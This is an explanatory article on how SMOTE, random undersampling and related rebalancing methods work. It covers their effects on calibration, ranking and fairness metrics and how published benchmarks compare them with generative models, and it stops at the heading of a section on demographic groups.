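# SMOTE and Random Undersampling as Rebalancing Baselines, and Why They Can Mislead for Demographic Groups

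## How SMOTE and random undersampling work

SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) and random undersampling are two simple ways to balance the classes in a data set before training a predictive model. SMOTE adds artificial records to the smaller class, while random undersampling deletes randomly chosen records from the larger one. Both come from work on rare outcomes, such as an uncommon disease or a fraudulent transaction.

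Researchers now also apply SMOTE and random undersampling when the small class is a demographic group, such as women or Black patients. There the two methods mostly serve as simple baselines for a newer method, usually a generative model. *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness* (2025), for example, used a neural network called CA-GAN to produce artificial records of Black patients, then compared how well a classifier predicted high blood lactate, a warning sign in sepsis, among Black and White patients. If such a model scores better than SMOTE or undersampling at balancing a demographic group, the artificial records may really help the group. But the baseline may have been a poor fit for the task, or the score may measure something other than better predictions. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the baselines do to a data set and what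 problem they were meant to solve.

### Why a rare class causes trouble

The mammography data used to illustrate the method in *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) shows the problem clearly. Of its 11,183 samples, 260 were calcifications, small calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. A rule that labels every sample harmless is 97.68 percent accurate but finds no calcifications. An ordinary decision tree was slightly less accurate on the same data, at about 97 percent, according to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method's history.

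Most learning algorithms try to reduce total error, counting every record equally. Errors on the calcifications can add at most 2.32 percentage points to the error rate, so an algorithm gains little by getting them right. A decision tree, for example, divides the space of measurements into boxes and gives each box the label that most of its training records have. In one plot of the mammography data, three calcifications fall in a box full of harmless samples, so the tree mislabels all three.

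A rare class can be easy to learn at almost any class ratio if it is well separated from the common one. Intharah and colleagues list sources of difficulty other than rarity, including overlap between the classes, mislabelled or stray records, and a small class split into scattered clumps.

### Deleting, duplicating and reweighting

Random undersampling is the crudest way to balance classes. In the mammography data, an analyst keeps all 260 calcifications and 260 randomly chosen harmless samples, then discards the other 10,663 harmless samples, about 95 percent of the data. Always guessing "harmless" is then only 50 percent accurate on the balanced data.

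Random oversampling instead duplicates randomly chosen records of the smaller class until the classes match, which for the mammography data means about 42 copies of each calcification. Neither undersampling nor oversampling has to make the classes equal. *Influence of Resampling on Accuracy of Imbalanced Classification* (Burnaev, Erofeev and Papanov, 2017) describes the amount of resampling with a multiplier m, the factor by which the ratio between the classes shrinks. Undersampling deletes a share (m − 1)/m of the larger class, and oversampling adds m − 1 times the size of the smaller one, so m = 2 either halves the larger class or doubles the smaller one. Equalizing the classes is the usual practice, but it is not always a good one. On roughly 1,000 artificial and 100 real data sets, Burnaev and colleagues got much better results by searching for the best m than by equalizing, and with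 two of their three types of classifier, equalizing was worse than not resampling at all.

Reweighting leaves the records unchanged. The analyst sets the learning algorithm to count an error on a calcification as, say, 42 errors. For an algorithm that minimizes a sum of errors, giving a record a weight of 42 is equivalent to including 42 copies of it, so random oversampling is in effect a clumsy form of reweighting. The analyst can also train on the original data and lower the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which a case counts as positive.

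Chawla and colleagues use their decision trees to explain a weakness of duplication. If the training data contain 42 copies of one calcification, the tree will draw a tiny box around that point. The tree grows more branches and fits the known calcifications very closely, but the region it assigns to calcifications does not spread, so it still classifies a new case slightly to one side as harmless. On the mammography data, trees trained with heavy duplication were much larger than those trained with SMOTE and found fewer of the calcifications.

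### The SMOTE algorithm

SMOTE's answer is to put new records near the old ones instead of on top of them. Chawla and colleagues took the idea from handwriting recognition, where researchers had made extra training examples by rotating and skewing images of characters. Nobody can rotate a patient record, so SMOTE works on the numbers in it:

1. Take a record of the smaller class, the seed x_i.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours within the same class, by ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance.
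3. Pick one of the five at random as the partner x_j.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, every value being equally likely, and place the new record at x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i).
5. Give the new record the label of the smaller class, and repeat until there are enough.

If the seed has an age of 40 and a systolic blood pressure of 130, the partner has an age of 50 and a pressure of 140, and λ = 0.3, then the new record gets an age of 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 43 and a pressure of 130 + 0.3 × 10 = 133. The new record would nearly match the seed if λ were near 0, and the partner if λ were near 1.

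In the text of the 2002 paper, the same λ applies to every measurement, which keeps the new record on the straight line between the two real ones. The paper's pseudocode instead draws a new random number for each measurement, so it could produce a patient aged 43 with a pressure of 138. Later statements of the algorithm, such as the one in *SMOTE and Mirrors* (Ganev, Nazari and colleagues, 2025), use a single number per record.

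Two limits follow from the formula. A new record always lies between two existing ones, so if the oldest patient in the small class is 70, SMOTE will never produce one aged 75. The choice of neighbours also depends on units, because a gap of ten years counts as much as a gap of ten points of blood pressure unless the analyst rescales the columns first.

Intharah and colleagues break the procedure into six choices, each of which SMOTE settles in the simplest way. Every record of the small class can be a seed, and each seed gets the same number of new records. The partner is any of the seed's five neighbours with equal probability, and the new record can fall anywhere on the line between them. SMOTE discards nothing afterwards and runs once, before training. Because it needs a seed and five neighbours, SMOTE could not run in the survey's benchmark when the training data held five or fewer records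 of the small class. This limit hardly matters for a disease in a large hospital, but it can matter for deaths among the women of one ethnic minority.

Most later variants change one or more of these choices, often to concentrate new points near the boundary between the classes. Borderline-SMOTE changes how seeds are chosen. In the formulation given in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), a study of credit scoring, a small-class record is a seed if at least half, but not all, of its m nearest neighbours belong to the larger class. With ten neighbours, that means five to nine. A record with fewer than five is well inside its own class, and one with ten is probably an outlier. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of resampling methods, also describes a version that can place a new point between the seed and a neighbour in the larger class, but never more than halfway to that neighbour.

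ADASYN (Adaptive Synthetic Sampling) keeps every seed but varies how many new records each one gets. It computes the share of each seed's k nearest neighbours that belong to the larger class, then allocates new records in proportion to that share. Suppose three seeds have four, one and none of their five neighbours in the larger class, and the analyst wants 100 new records. The shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the seeds get 80, 20 and 0 new records. Both variants assume that a classifier needs help at the boundary between the classes. If the records there are errors or oddities, both will generate more records like them.

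### Columns that are not numbers

Sex, ethnicity and type of admission are categories, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Chawla and colleagues proposed SMOTE-NC (for "nominal" and "continuous") for data that mix categories and numbers. Most patient and census records are mixed, so studies of demographic groups often use this version.

SMOTE-NC sets the distance between any two different categories, such as "emergency" and "planned", to the median of the numerical columns' standard deviations within the small class. Suppose the standard deviation is 12 for age and 16 for blood pressure, so the median is 14. The two patients in the earlier example differ by 10 on each, so they are √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 apart. If one was an emergency admission and the other was planned, the distance becomes √(10² + 10² + 14²) ≈ 19.9.

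Numbers in the new record then come from the usual formula, while each categorical feature takes the value that most of the seed's nearest neighbours have. This vote favours common values. If 20 percent of a class has some category, and that category is distributed at random among neighbours, at least three of five neighbours will have it only about 6 percent of the time. The distance rule weakens this effect because records that share a category lie closer together, but a rare category will still tend to get rarer. The vote also applies to a demographic column if the analyst leaves one in the features. When the small class is a demographic group, the vote can even set the outcome label.

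SMOTE-NC needs at least some numerical columns. Chawla and colleagues tried it on only one data set, Adult, which contains 48,842 census records with income as the outcome and has since become widely used in fairness research. SMOTE-NC ranked cases less well than plain undersampling, and SMOTE on the numerical columns alone also did no better than undersampling. They suggested this happened because some columns vary so much within the small class that new records fall among those of the larger class.

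The 2002 experiments always combined SMOTE with undersampling. The researchers first added artificial records to the small class, by between 50 and 500 percent, then undersampled the larger class in steps. They compared this combination with plain undersampling. Ganev and colleagues describe a version that is common today, which adds artificial records until the classes are equal and deletes nothing. A paper that names "SMOTE" as its baseline may therefore be using a method that the original experiments did not test.

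### Four things to balance

It is obvious what to equalize when an outcome is rare, but with a demographic group there are several possibilities, and they lead to very different data sets. For example, a data set might contain 1,200 hospital patients, 800 men and 400 women. If 160 of the men and 40 of the women died, the base rate (the share of a group that has the outcome) is 20 percent for men and 10 percent for women. Here sex is the group, death is the outcome, and each combination of the two, such as women who died, is a cell.

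| Target | Men, survived | Men, died | Women, survived | Women, died | Records to add | Records to delete instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 640 | 160 | 360 | 40 | | |
| Outcome balancing | 640 | 800 | 360 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Group balancing | 640 | 160 | 720 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| Cell balancing | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 1,360 | 1,040 |
| Ratio matching | 640 | 160 | 360 | 90 | 50 | 200 |

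Outcome balancing makes deaths as common as survivals, regardless of sex. Group balancing makes women as numerous as men, whatever their outcomes. Cell balancing makes all four sex-outcome cells the same size. Ratio matching adds or deletes records until every group has the same base rate. The middle columns show the result of adding records, assuming that added deaths keep the original mix of men and women and that added women die at the original rate. The last column shows how many records an analyst would delete to reach the same target by undersampling.

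Outcome balancing reduces women's share of the data from 33 to 28 percent. Cell balancing by deletion keeps only 160 of the 1,200 patients, because it cuts every cell to 40, the number of women who died. Ratio matching changes the data least by far, but it raises the death rate among women in the training data from 10 to 20 percent.

The number of cells grows quickly as attributes are added. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) splits the Adult data by sex, race and income into eight cells, the smallest with about 0.5 percent of the records. It compares four targets, three of which match group balancing, cell balancing and ratio matching. The fourth, called "class", equalizes outcomes separately inside each group. In the example above, it would give 640 men and 360 women for each outcome, unlike outcome balancing. Papers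 name these targets differently, which matters when comparing methods. If a generative model balances the cells while SMOTE balances only the outcome, the score reflects the choice of target as well as the quality of the artificial records.

### How researchers keep score

Suppose someone trains a model on these patients and it flags those it predicts will die. On a test set of the same make-up, it does this:

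| | Died, flagged | Died, missed | Survived, flagged | Survived, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 40 | 64 | 576 |
| Women | 20 | 20 | 18 | 342 |

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, here 1,058 of 1,200, or 88 percent. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of actual deaths that the model flags, here 140 of 200, or 70 percent. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, here 140 of 222, or 63 percent. F1, here 0.66, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. The false positive rate is the share of survivors whom the model flags, here 82 of 1,000.

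All of these depend on the decision threshold. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 is classified as negative at a threshold of 0.5 and positive at 0.2, so moving the threshold changes every number in the table without changing the model. ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the mammography data, Chawla and colleagues got 0.926 from undersampling alone and 0.933 from their best combination of SMOTE and undersampling. The best combination gained less than 0.01 over undersampling alone on each of the eight data sets in that comparison.

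ROC AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match actual death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent will die. Balancing the outcomes tends to worsen calibration because the model learns from data in which death is much more common than in the hospital.

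Intharah and colleagues point out that precision depends on how common the outcome is. A gap in F1 between demographic groups can therefore come entirely from their base rates. If a model flagged 75 percent of deaths and 10 percent of survivors in both sexes, its error rates would be the same for men and women. Its F1 would still be 0.70 for the men, whose base rate is 20 percent, and 0.57 for the women, whose base rate is lower.

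The equalized odds gap, a common measure of fairness between groups, compares their true and false positive rates and is zero when both rates are the same for each group. In the table, the true positive rate is 75 percent for men and 50 percent for women, and the false positive rate is 10 percent for men and 5 percent for women. Panagiotou and colleagues add the two differences, which gives 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Some researchers report only the larger difference, 0.25.

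Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the group or cell where it does worst, so it depends heavily on how the groups are defined. When patients are grouped by sex, men have the lowest accuracy, at 87 percent compared with 90.5 percent for women. The lowest accuracy falls to 50 percent, for women who died, when patients are divided into cells by both sex and outcome.

A gap can also shrink because a model gets worse for one group, which is called levelling down. If a new model flagged only 80 of the 160 dying men and changed nothing else, the equalized odds gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.05, but the model would miss 40 more deaths among men and help no women.

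Leakage occurs when information from test records reaches the training data and inflates the test scores. SMOTE can easily cause it if an analyst runs it before setting the test patients aside. A test patient may then have served as the partner of a training record, in which case the synthetic 43-year-old in the worked example would carry part of that patient's values into training.

### Generative models and their baselines

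Generative augmentation creates synthetic records with a model trained on the whole data set, instead of interpolating between two records as SMOTE does. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to generate records and another to distinguish them from real ones, so that each improves against the other. TVAE, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them, then generates new records from newly sampled numbers. Diffusion models such as TabDDPM gradually add noise to real records and train a network to reverse the process, so that it can turn pure noise into a plausible patient record. Some researchers use language models to write table rows as text. In principle, these models can capture relationships across all the columns at once, whereas SMOTE uses only a seed record and a few of its neighbours. But they have to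 learn those relationships from the data, and the group in question is small by definition.

SMOTE became the usual baseline largely because it is easy to use. It has one main setting, requires no model of the data, and works with any classifier. The Python toolbox described in *Imbalanced-learn* (2016) runs it with a single call, and Intharah and colleagues count about 5.7 million downloads of the toolbox in the 30 days to 9 November 2026, including automated installs. Undersampling is simpler still and was the leading baseline before SMOTE. Chawla and colleagues summarised the earlier literature as favouring deletion of majority examples over duplication of minority ones.

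SMOTE was also hard to beat. *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a diffusion model, included SMOTE as a "simple sanity check" and cited a 2020 study in which it had outperformed GANs at enlarging a small class. *TabDDPM* extended SMOTE beyond its original purpose by using interpolation to generate entire data sets.

When Panagiotou and colleagues timed the methods on the Adult data, SMOTE-NC was faster overall than the neural networks but slower at generating records. It needed 0.016 seconds of preparation, while TVAE took 74 seconds to train and CTGAN took 215. SMOTE-NC then took 19 seconds to draw 10,000 records, which the neural networks did in a fraction of a second. A generator built from simple decision trees finished both steps in 1.3 seconds.

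With very little data, whether SMOTE does better than the generative models CTGAN and TabDDPM depends on the data set. *Active Tabular Augmentation via Policy-Guided Diffusion Inpainting* (2026) includes tests with as few as 20 training records, where the small classes are outcomes and not demographic groups. On protein measurements from mice, a classifier reached 36 percent accuracy with the 20 real records alone, 41 with SMOTE, 34 with TabDDPM and 32 with CTGAN, with a spread of about four points on each figure. The paper's own method reached 45. On a second data set of the same size, SMOTE lowered accuracy from 66 to 59 percent, while CTGAN and TabDDPM stayed within about three points of 66.

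## What resampling does when the class is the outcome

Balancing a rare outcome inflates a model's predicted risks by an amount we can calculate with simple arithmetic. This inflation accounts for most of the effect of random undersampling on the predictions, and much of the effect of SMOTE.

### How balancing shifts predicted probabilities

Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 patients, of whom 1,000 died and 19,000 survived. An analyst keeps all the deaths and a random 1,000 of the survivors, so each survivor stays in the data with probability β = 1/19. In the original records, 400 patients have similar ages, blood pressure and test results, and 20 of them died, a risk of 5 percent. After undersampling, all 20 deaths remain but only about 20 of the 380 survivors do. A model that learns accurately from the balanced data will therefore estimate these patients' risk of dying at about 50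 percent.

The same reasoning works for any true risk p. Similar patients contribute deaths in proportion to p and remaining survivors in proportion to β(1 − p), so the risk in the undersampled data is

p_s = p / (p + β(1 − p))

For p = 0.05 this gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.053 × 0.95) = 0.5. With the same β, a true risk of 1 percent becomes 16 percent, and 20 percent becomes 83 percent. Undersampling multiplies every patient's odds of death, the ratio of deaths to survivals, by 1/β, here 19, so odds of 1 to 19 become 1 to 1. Including each death 19 times has the same effect, and so would SMOTE if its artificial deaths had the same distribution as the real ones.

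An analyst who knows β can undo the shift. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) gives the correction as

p = βp_s / (βp_s − p_s + 1)

which turns 0.5 back into 0.05.

Because p_s rises whenever p rises, resampling keeps patients in the same order of risk and leaves ROC AUC unchanged. It does change which patients a fixed threshold flags. A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced scale corresponds to 0.05 on the original scale, so the balanced model at 0.5 flags the same patients as a model trained on all the data with a threshold of 0.05. Whenever balancing makes the classes equal in size, the equivalent threshold is the base rate.

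A model trained on the original data can seem to ignore a rare outcome because, at a threshold of 0.5, it flags only patients who are more likely to die than to survive. With a base rate of 5 percent, there may be very few of those, even if the model ranks patients well. Balancing the classes gets more patients flagged, but so does lowering the threshold, which discards no data and leaves probabilities that a doctor can read as risks. A classifier trained on resampled data and not corrected for the changed class proportions does better on the class that was overrepresented in training, but *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) reports that its overall accuracy almost always suffers.

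The equivalence is exact only for a learner that recovers the true probabilities from whatever data it gets. In the example, the undersampled model has 2,000 records instead of 20,000, so its estimates are noisier. Some learners also add bias. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* shows that the correction formula is unsuitable for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests' estimates of the base rate changed with the share of negatives kept, and a bias in the individual trees can explain this.

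A common alternative is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from a model's scores to the outcomes in held-out data. In *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) warn against using it routinely for this purpose, but argue that it may be appropriate if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

### Calibration on clinical data

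Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested resampling on ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients and base rates from 1.9 to 34.9 percent. They trained each risk model on the original data, then again after each of undersampling, random oversampling and SMOTE, which all made the outcomes equal in number. The test data kept their original balance. The median change in ROC AUC was −0.002 for random oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically significant) and −0.01 for SMOTE.

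The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, got worse by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. For deaths among sepsis patients, it rose from 0.067 to about 0.225 with all three methods, while ROC AUC stayed at 0.70.

Their results also allow a direct check of the formula. The calibration intercept measures the average error in predicted risk on the log-odds scale. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the model overestimates risk. Since balancing multiplies the odds by 1/β, the intercept should be about −ln(1/β). The table compares this value with the measured intercepts for six of the data sets.

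| Outcome and model | Base rate | Implied by the formula | Original data | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
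| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

Undersampling came within 0.25 of the implied value every time. SMOTE matched it for logistic regression, which fits one smooth trend to the data, but fell well short for the boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. A likely reason is that flexible models can confine their high predictions to small regions around the artificial records, much as the decision trees in the first SMOTE paper formed tiny boxes around duplicated records. Real patients outside those regions then keep roughly their old probabilities. The formula fits badly on one of the other data sets, weekly low blood sugar in type 1 diabetes, where undersampling moved the intercept to −1.02 but the stated base rate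 implies −2.24.

Undersampling improved ranking in one case. In a data set of 3.7 million measurements used to predict low blood sugar in intensive care, it raised a random forest's ROC AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. SMOTE had the best Brier score for cardiovascular deaths, where the original model was badly calibrated, but it cut ROC AUC from 0.73 to 0.62. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes and did not systematically test ways to recalibrate the models.

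Earlier results are mostly similar. Intharah and colleagues describe simulations by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022), in which resampling with any of the three methods made logistic regression strongly overestimate risk and did not improve its ROC AUC. Yang and colleagues (2024) found the same overestimation after random over- and undersampling across 1,566 models built from four health databases. The survey's own search of the medical literature found 14 studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Oversampling worsened calibration in nine, did no harm in four and had mixed results in one.

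Models trained on the original data can be poorly calibrated too. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) summarizes work by Wallace and Dahabreh, who found that predicted probabilities for the rare class are systematically too low even when overall calibration looks good. *Reviving Threshold-Moving* (2016) reports that Wallace and Dahabreh also improved the Brier score among positives, without worsening it overall, by undersampling many times and averaging the resulting models. But a Brier score computed only on positives is a lenient test of balancing, because anything that raises all predictions improves it. Even a perfect model gives a patient with a 5 percent risk a prediction of 0.05, and if that patient dies the squared error is 0.90.

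Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested random forests and boosted trees on five public data sets and found that SMOTE worsened calibration much less than undersampling did. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies across ten bins of predictions, rose from 0.052 to 0.061 with SMOTE and to 0.186 with undersampling. SMOTE also raised ROC AUC from 0.850 to 0.867. Four of the five data sets had fewer than four negatives per positive, so the formula implies only a modest shift for them. In the clinical data, SMOTE's shift was also incomplete for tree ensembles.

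The fifth data set had 70 negatives per positive and only 34 positives, and undersampling raised calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 records, because a forest trained on a balanced random subsample of that size did equally badly. But that subsample was also artificially balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small sample from the effect of the shifted base rate.

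Platt scaling cut the SMOTE models' calibration error to 0.021, well below the untreated baseline's. It also returned ROC AUC to 0.848, erasing SMOTE's gain in ranking. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, and a recalibrated baseline might have done just as well. The correction formula did not repair SMOTE the way it repairs undersampling, because SMOTE changes where the positives lie as well as how many there are.

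### Where SMOTE's artificial records fall

Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov (2023), in *A theoretical distribution analysis of synthetic minority oversampling technique*, derived the probability distribution of the records that SMOTE generates. This distribution generally differs from that of the real class, by an amount that depends on the number of columns, real records and neighbours.

Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) proved in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that if SMOTE keeps its usual five neighbours, its artificial records reproduce the small class's distribution more and more closely as the class grows. But they do so by moving closer to their seeds. With more real patients, each patient's five nearest neighbours are nearer, so a point on the line between the patient and a neighbour is nearly a copy of the patient.

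The typical distance from a new record to its seed is proportional to (K/n)^(1/d), where K is the number of neighbours, n the number of real records in the small class and d the number of columns. For K = 5 and n = 1,000, this factor is 0.07 with two columns and 0.77 with twenty. SMOTE therefore produces close copies of real records when the table has few columns and many records. In a wide table the nearest neighbours are far away, so SMOTE interpolates between patients who have little in common.

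The researchers also measured the copying in a simulation. They drew points uniformly at random from a square, generated 1,000 artificial points with SMOTE, and measured the average distance from each artificial point to the nearest original. They then divided this by the average for 1,000 fresh points from the square. A ratio near 1 means that the artificial points are as varied as fresh data, and a ratio near 0 means that they are copies. The ratio rose with the number of originals when K rose too, but not when K stayed at five.

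SMOTE creates few artificial records near the edge of a class, and raising K widens the strip where they are sparse. Each new record lies on a line between two neighbours, and few of those lines pass near the edge. Sakho and colleagues proved that SMOTE's density falls towards zero at the edge even where real records are common. When the class is patients who died, few artificial records therefore resemble the youngest, the oldest or those with the most extreme test results.

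SMOTE may still be useful for training. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the error on SMOTE's records and the error on the true class, and derives a performance guarantee for one family of classifiers. But a model trained only on near-copies should behave much like one trained on duplicates. Sakho and colleagues found this when they fixed the depth of the trees in a random forest. When they tuned the depth, SMOTE sometimes did better than duplication, probably because distinct points let the trees split further.

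### More columns than records

Gene-expression studies often measure thousands of genes in a few hundred people or fewer. *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (Blagus and Lusa, 2013) showed that, in such data, interpolated values have about two-thirds of the variance of the original class. With that many columns, a seed and its neighbour are nearly independent draws from the class, each with the same variance. The new value is (1 − λ) times one plus λ times the other, so its variance is (1 − λ)² + λ² times the original. Averaged over λ between 0 and 1, this factor is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

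The class SMOTE produces has the right average but too little spread. It also looks larger than it is, and each artificial record is strongly correlated with the two real records it was made from. Standard tests for genes that differ between the classes will therefore give p-values that are too small, so genes with no real connection to the disease can look significant.

SMOTE also distorts nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a new patient by the most similar known ones. If patients' values in a column are independent and have variance σ², the expected squared difference between two patients is 2σ². Between a patient and an artificial record it is σ² + (2/3)σ², about 17 percent less. In a table with few columns, random variation hides this gap. Over hundreds of columns the gap adds up, and almost every new patient is closest to an artificial record. In Blagus and Lusa's simulation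 with 80 training samples, 36 of them in the smaller class, this happened by 300 columns, even though the two classes did not differ.

On data with 1,000 columns, SMOTE had almost no effect on most of the classifiers tested. The main exception was nearest-neighbour methods, which assigned nearly everyone to the small class after SMOTE if they used all the columns, but did well if the analyst first selected a few informative ones. Adjusting the threshold helped random forests and support vector machines. Random undersampling was more effective than SMOTE, so a study that reports only SMOTE on data with this many columns may be using the weaker of the two baselines.

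The benchmark by Intharah and colleagues included five data sets with at least 100 columns. SMOTE beat no resampling in 24 of 30 comparisons by G-mean, which depends on the threshold, but in only 9 of 30 by PR AUC, which does not.

### Benchmarks of ranking and classification

G-mean is the square root of the true positive rate times the true negative rate. PR AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Like ROC AUC, it measures how well a model ranks cases, but it falls sharply if false positives outnumber the rare positive cases.

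The main part of the benchmark covered 106 data sets and six learners, from single decision trees to boosted ones, giving 636 pairs. The researchers applied SMOTE only within the training portion of each split. SMOTE beat no resampling in 83.5 percent of the pairs by G-mean, with a median gain of 0.056, and in 61.8 percent by F1. It won in 49.7 percent by ROC AUC, with a median gain of zero, and in only 34.3 percent by PR AUC. It worsened the Brier score in 470 of the 636 pairs.

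A moved threshold would produce this pattern. If the scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same variance, the threshold with the best G-mean is midway between the two class averages, which is where training on balanced data puts it. A new resampling method judged by G-mean can therefore look good without ranking patients any better.

With random forests and boosted trees, tuning the threshold on the training data gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by medians of 0.039 and 0.040 respectively. SMOTE probably did worse because it doesn't raise these models' predicted probabilities for the minority class enough, so a threshold of 0.5 is still too high. The calibration intercepts suggest this partial shift. Class weights did about as well as SMOTE on every measure compared.

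In *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022) compared balancing with threshold tuning on 73 data sets. They chose the resampling settings and the thresholds on separate validation data. The table gives the average F1 for six of their seven classifiers. The last three in the table are modern boosted-tree programs.

| Classifier | No balancing, threshold 0.5 | No balancing, tuned threshold | SMOTE, threshold 0.5 |
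|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.188 | 0.303 | 0.411 |
| Decision tree | 0.443 | 0.471 | 0.462 |
| AdaBoost | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.487 |
| LightGBM | 0.398 | 0.504 | 0.513 |
| XGBoost | 0.436 | 0.515 | 0.513 |
| CatBoost | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.529 |

Tuning the threshold closes almost the whole gap between the first and third columns for every classifier except the neural network. Comparing only those two columns, without accounting for this, makes SMOTE look valuable for every classifier. Random oversampling was about as good as SMOTE for the strong classifiers, with an F1 of 0.525 for CatBoost.

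Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, seems to favour SMOTE more. Across 45 tasks and four kinds of model, SMOTE with threshold tuning raised F1 by an average of 0.076, while tuning alone raised it by 0.059, so SMOTE itself added about 0.017. That average combines a gain of about 0.135 for the neural network with losses of about 0.01 for random forests, 0.02 for boosted trees and 0.04 for logistic regression. Thirty of the 45 tasks used artificial data and ten more involved recognizing one handwritten digit at a time, so these averages may not carry over to patient records.

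The same work shows the risk of relying on one data set. On a widely used set of credit-card transactions, 1 in 578 of them fraudulent, a random forest reached an F1 of 0.861 with no treatment and gained nothing from threshold tuning. But across the 45 tasks, random forests gained more from tuning than any other model, 0.101 on average. The benefit was largest at 15 to 40 negatives per positive and smaller beyond 100, perhaps because the validation data then held too few positives to set a threshold reliably.

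SMOTE may be even less useful for newer models. Intharah and colleagues also tested TabPFN-3.5, a model trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables that can predict on a new table without further training. SMOTE lowered its ROC AUC by a median of 0.017 and its PR AUC by 0.032, and worsened its Brier score. Without resampling, TabPFN ranked cases better than random forests or boosted trees did with or without SMOTE.

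### Where balancing helps

Kovács (2019), the largest independent comparison of oversampling methods, tested 85 methods on 104 data sets with four learners. As Intharah and colleagues report, SMOTE did better on average than no resampling for every learner and every metric. ROC AUC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 with a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 with a decision tree. The best of the newer methods improved on plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009.

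Those gains are in ranking, so a moved threshold cannot explain them. They are possible because weak learners don't recover the true probabilities. A decision tree that puts nearly every patient in a "survived" leaf gives them all similar scores, and extra deaths in the training data can lead it to separate patients it would otherwise group together. Chawla and colleagues (2002) similarly found that SMOTE with undersampling gave better ROC curves than adjusting the misclassification costs or class frequencies inside two simple learners.

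Elor and Averbuch-Elor found gains for weak learners too. SMOTE raised the average ROC AUC from 0.673 to 0.804 for their neural network and from 0.790 to 0.808 for decision trees. It did not help CatBoost, which scored 0.889 without it and 0.887 with it. CatBoost on the original data also beat every weak classifier trained on balanced data, so an analyst who can choose the model has little reason to balance.

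Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend balancing in three situations. The first is when the analyst has to use a weak learner. The second is when nobody can change the threshold, as with some older software that returns only a yes or no. Random oversampling is then enough for a strong classifier. The third is when the analyst already knows good settings for the resampling method from similar data. Every classifier in their experiments improved when they picked the settings that scored best on the test data, which is how Kovács and the original SMOTE experiments chose theirs. Elor and Averbuch-Elor note that some of this improvement may be overfitting to the test data, and that settings this good are rarely known in advance.

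Rebalancing may also help when the outcome is very rare. Sakho and colleagues compared ten rebalancing strategies on 13 data sets, using random forests and PR AUC, and no strategy beat leaving the data alone on 11 of them. They then deleted positives to create 18 harder data sets, with positives at 20, 10 or 1 percent. Across the original and harder data sets, at least one strategy clearly beat no rebalancing on six. Average PR AUC on those six was 0.388 with no rebalancing, 0.391 with SMOTE, 0.395 with random oversampling and 0.409 with their own variant, which draws new records from a normal distribution around a seed record and its neighbours. These averages overstate the general benefit of rebalancing because they cover only the data sets where it helped, and even there SMOTE gained only 0.003.

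Undersampling often did much worse when positives were very scarce. On a speech-sound data set reduced to 1 percent positives, it cut PR AUC from 0.198 to 0.086, while SMOTE raised it to 0.224. Each training set had roughly 30 positives, so undersampling left the random forest with only about 60 training records.

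## What resampling does, in theory, when the class is a demographic group

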